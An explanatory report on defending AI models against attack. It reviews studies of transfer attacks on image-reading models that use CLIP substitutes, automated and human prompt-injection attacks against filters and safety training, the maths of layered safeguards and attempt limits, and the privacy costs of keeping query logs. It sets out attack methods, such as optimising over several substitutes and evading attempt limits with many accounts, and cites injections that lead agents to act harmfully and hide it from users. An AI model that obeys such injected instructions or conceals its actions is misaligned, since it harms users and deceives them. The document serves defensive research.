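A provider can often reduce the drawbacks in this table by tuning a defence or spending more on it. But tuning cannot make a detector that compares queries recognise an attack from its first query, or stop attackers from disabling a filter on a computer they control. Transfer attacks and the location of the weights therefore matter most when choosing a defence.

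### Attacks prepared on another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker searches for an adversarial input on a substitute model and sends the target only the finished input. The attacker can build the substitute from the target's answers, as researchers did to imitate Proofpoint's email filter. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) applies this method to language models, training an open model to imitate a commercial service's safety filters. Building a substitute takes many queries, but the attacker can reuse it for any number of attacks.

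An attacker can use an existing model as a substitute for the target without querying the target. For example, anyone can download CLIP, a family of open networks that convert pictures and captions into comparable lists of numbers. The attacker then has the weights and can use the gradients to construct the attack.

An attack built on a substitute model carries over to the real one when both respond to the same features in similar ways. Suppose a substitute for the picture filter computes its "banned" score from three features as 3a + b − 2c, while the real filter uses 2a + 2b − c. If the attacker lowers a and b by 0.1 and raises c by 0.1, the substitute's score falls by 0.6 and the real filter's by 0.5, although the attacker never saw the real filter's weights. If the real filter had used 2a − 2b − c, its score would have fallen by only 0.1.

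Attackers can't check this agreement in advance, so they often use several substitutes and look for a change δ that works on all of them:

max over δ of (1/M) Σ sₘ(x + δ, t), with no colour value changed by more than ε

Here M is the number of substitutes, and sₘ is the similarity that substitute m computes between the altered picture and a target picture t. A change that fools several different models is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of any one of them.

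Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used three versions of CLIP to alter pictures, then sent them to ten commercial models that read images, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. On average, 77.1 per cent of the pictures made a model describe the attacker's target scene instead of the real one. With an earlier method using the same three CLIP models, the success rate was 36.2 per cent. Preparing a picture took about four minutes on one consumer graphics card. The changes were fairly large, up to 16 levels per colour value. When they halved the limit to 8, the success rate on six of the models fell from 81.4 to 47.7 per cent.

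Two models were also tested as picture filters. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3 per cent of unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1 per cent after it, while Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.7 to 1.0 per cent. Letting the model reason for longer didn't reliably help. In the image description test, high reasoning effort raised the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 from 64 to 70 per cent.

Text attacks transfer less evenly between models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested strings optimised automatically on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. They worked between 22 and 36 per cent of the time on larger Qwen models but less than 2 per cent of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Injections written as persuasive text did much better in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025). Those that worked on GPT-5 also worked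 on other models 82.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 per cent for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. The difference is partly because the other models include weaker ones that many injections would fool anyway. Still, an attacker who gets past a strong model can expect the same text to work on many others.

A stateful detector has little chance of catching a transfer attack. According to Park and colleagues, the label-only attack HopSkipJump uses 96 per cent of its queries to estimate which way to change the picture. A transfer attacker does that work on their own computer, where no provider can monitor it. If one picture fails, the attacker can send another that looks nothing like it. At a success rate of 77 per cent, the chance that at least one of two pictures works is about 95 per cent, if their results are independent.

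A query history becomes useful once an attack is circulating. If thousands of people send the same published jailbreak, the provider can match each copy to the first one it identified. But the detector can't identify that first copy by comparing it with earlier queries, so someone has to identify it another way.

A stateless filter or the model itself therefore has to stop a new transfer attack, and both are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public filters for language models. The best filter correctly classified 91.0 per cent of prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8 per cent of new prompts, possibly because its training data included the benchmarks.

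*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that adversarial training made two open models more resistant both to images crafted using the other model and to attackers who have the model's weights. That test limited changes to 4 levels per colour value, a quarter of what Nie and colleagues allowed in their attack, so it doesn't show that the training would stop that attack.

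### Filters and training under the same attackers

Researchers usually test each defence with different attacks, so the published attack success rates can't be compared. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences for language models with methods adapted to each one. The defences included special instructions, training, filters and checks that rely on a secret. The published attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded over 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

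In one part of the study, the same automated attacker tried to inject instructions into 80 agent tasks, using up to 800 queries per task. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and for Meta SecAlign, a version of it trained to resist injections. PromptGuard, Model Armor and PIGuard are filters. The fixed attack used one known template. The median query count covers only the tasks in which the adaptive attacker succeeded.

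| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35% | 100% | 14 | 56.7% |
| Training | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73.2% |
| PromptGuard | 35% | 99% | 22 | 57.7% |
| Model Armor | 33% | 82% | 22 | 50.5% |
| PIGuard | 1% | 61% | 45 | 30.9% |
| Training and Model Armor | 4% | 82% | 70 | 57.7% |
| Training and PIGuard | 0% | 64% | 93 | 38.1% |

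Although training and PIGuard both worked well against the fixed attack, training alone had almost no effect on the adaptive attacker's final success rate. PIGuard did better, but the agent then completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks as before, which would make such a strict filter hard to sell.

Adding training to a filter didn't lower the attacker's success rate. The difference between 61 and 64 per cent is only two or three tasks out of 80. But the attacker needed about twice as many queries when the provider added training to PIGuard, and about three times as many with Model Armor. The extra queries help little if attackers can keep trying, but much more if the provider closes their accounts after a few dozen attempts. The test didn't include account closures.

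The test was harsh on both kinds of defence in some respects. The attacker received the filters' confidence scores, which a service would normally withhold, and Meta SecAlign's developers had trained it on tasks without tools. But people collectively did better than the automated attacker. It succeeded in 69 per cent of the 29 scenarios that both attacked, while at least one person succeeded in each. Nasr and colleagues conclude that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers but that stacking more of them doesn't solve the problem.

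One stateful detector, which keeps a history of queries, has done well against an attack that depends on many queries. *MalProtect* (2023) compares defences for malware detectors. The attack evaded defences without a query history more than 70 per cent of the time on average, and earlier stateful detectors more than 60 per cent of the time in most cases. It evaded MalProtect, a newer stateful detector, at most about 18 per cent of the time. However, Feng and colleagues defeated another stateful malware detector by adapting their attacks, so an attacker who adapts to MalProtect may also do better.

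More recent models resist injection better than Llama does. In a competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. An attempt succeeded if the agent did something harmful and, in most scenarios, hid it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not comparable with those of Nasr and colleagues, who count a task as lost if any of up to 800 queries succeeds.

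### What layers and attempt limits add

Suppose a filter misses 4 per cent of attacks and the model, without the filter, complies with 20 per cent. If the two fail independently, an attack gets past both 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.8 per cent of the time. If the attacks that get past the filter also tend to work on the model, the rate can be as high as 4 per cent, at which point the model's training adds no protection to the filter's.

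Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that judge the same input:

s = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which attacks get past each layer, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. With 4 and 20 per cent, the square root is about 0.078. A modest correlation of 0.2 therefore raises the success rate from 0.8 to 2.4 per cent, and it reaches 4 per cent at a correlation of 0.41, the highest possible with these two rates.

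Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. Without safeguards, their first attack succeeded 74 per cent of the time. A separate classifier for prompts and answers reduced this to 3 per cent, but five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. One of those five, a probe on the model's activations, distinguished ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well but blocked none of the attacks. A second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the classifier 19 per cent of the time.

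The safeguards tended to fail on the same forbidden requests, but two separate runs of the attack on the model with no safeguards also tended to succeed on the same requests. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the defence, so a provider can't assume that two layers will fail independently just because they work differently.

Calculations from each safeguard's separate results also underestimated wrongful refusals by the full stack, giving a rate of 60 per cent when the actual rate was 83 per cent. The harmless prompts in these tests were chosen to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary customers would see fewer refusals. Even so, a provider needs to test the whole service, because the combined layers determine both what an attacker must get past and how often customers are wrongly refused.

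An attacker's chances also depend on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

| How the two layers fail | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 0.8% | 4% | 55% |
| With a correlation of 0.2 | 2.4% | 11% | 91% |
| On the same inputs as far as possible | 4% | 18% | 98% |

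If the filter's failures are independent, limiting an attacker to five attempts instead of 100 reduces their chance of success from 55 to 4 per cent. Halving the filter's miss rate while still allowing 100 attempts would reduce it only to 33 per cent. A provider may therefore gain more from closing accounts early than from an expensive improvement to its classifier.

The assumption that real attempts are independent is only a rough one. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successes on each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts. That fits a constant success rate, but the totals combine many people and scenarios and may hide how individual attackers improved.

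A limit on attempts works only if the provider can tell who is making them. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) points out that some stateful defences assume that queries can be linked to identifiable people who rarely cooperate with each other. An attacker with 20 accounts and five attempts on each has 100 attempts in total. With prompt injection, an attacker can also practise on their own account, using an email like the one they plan to send, so only the finished attack appears in the victim's account.

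### When only one kind of defence is available

A model that runs on phones needs built-in defences. If a company ships a malware scanner as an app, an attacker can install it, extract the weights and search for a file that the scanner misses, without sending the company any queries. The attacker can then send that file to other people, whose copies of the scanner still have whatever resistance they gained in training. The company can include a separate filter in the app, but the attacker can study that too. In this setting, adversarial training is worth its drawbacks, even though its protection is far from complete.

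The person running a leaked or openly published language model may be the attacker. They can leave out the filters, try as many prompts as they like and retrain the weights to remove refusals. In the earlier example, a model that complies with 20 per cent of attacks would have a 67 per cent chance of complying at least once in five independent attempts. Refusal training still deters people who won't make the effort, but it can't keep a dangerous ability from someone who has the weights and is willing to retrain them. A developer who considers an ability too dangerous to protect with refusal training alone has to remove it before release or keep the weights private.

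Publishing a small model's weights can also make a larger hosted model from the same family easier to attack. The strings optimised on the small Qwen model worked far better on larger Qwen models than on GPT-5 or Claude. This may be partly because GPT-5 and Claude resist such attacks better in general. A company that publishes a small model and sells access to a larger one should still test whether attacks on the small model work on the larger one, since outsiders can develop them using the published weights.

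Developers who build on another firm's model usually have to rely on filters, because they can't retrain the model and its owner won't know which actions are harmful in their business. For example, a company that runs a customer service agent can check documents before the agent reads them and block payments that a user didn't request.

Filters are also easier to repair when an attack becomes known. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) describes a weakness that let 69.4 per cent of attacks past a filter. Retraining the filter reduced this to about 1 per cent for the known families of attack, without changing the main model. However, the retrained filter flagged 0.7 per cent of harmless texts with a similar structure, up from 0.2 per cent. A simpler repair, based on a list of known patterns, blocked every attack from the known families but let through 23 per cent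 of those from new families.

Retraining the main model to fix a weakness could change its answers on any subject, so the developer would have to retest the whole model. Customers who run their own copies may never install the update. A provider that hosts its model can first add a filter against new attacks, then include those attacks in the next round of training.

### Query history and customers' privacy

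The history that stateful detection keeps may contain medical records, legal advice or unreleased software. Fingerprints expose less than full requests, but they aren't anonymous. Anyone who has the secret value used in Blacklight's hashes can fingerprint a known picture and check whether a customer sent it. To recognise a campaign from the meaning of its conversations, a provider may have to keep the text itself.

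Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, which forbid such storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* made an exception to these contracts from 9 June 2026, so organisations that want to use the company's most capable models generally have to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. One reason the company gives is that attackers can send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. At the 0.8 per cent rate from the example, at least one of 300 variations would succeed about 91 per cent of the time.

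By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and each access goes into a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. These rules limit who sees the data, but a bank or hospital may still be forbidden to let an outside company hold it.

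Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers about this objection. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the resulting system, in which customers control the storage and can also hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans recent traffic for signs of misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers who use their own storage pay their cloud provider for it.

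This suits a company whose employee is misusing the model or whose access key has been stolen, because the company wants to stop the abuse as much as Anthropic does. It would help little if the company itself were the attacker, since the warning would go to the people responsible, so the provider has to check carefully who may use the system. Separate storage could also make it harder to spot one campaign across several organisations, unless the provider can compare warnings between them.

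OpenAI is testing another approach, Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, while preserving zero retention. Customers would have to trust that the signal reveals nothing confidential. OpenAI would have to judge a suspected attack from very little information, which could make false alarms harder to correct.

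A provider can also limit attempts without keeping any text. It could store the number of blocked requests for each account and the date of the last one, and suspend the account at five. A bank would find this easier to accept than having 30 days of conversations stored. But the provider couldn't use the counts to detect similar prompts sent from several accounts, or attacks that the filter never blocked. If it resets the counts every 30 days, a patient attacker can make 60 attempts in a year. With a 0.8 per cent chance of success per attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 38 per cent.
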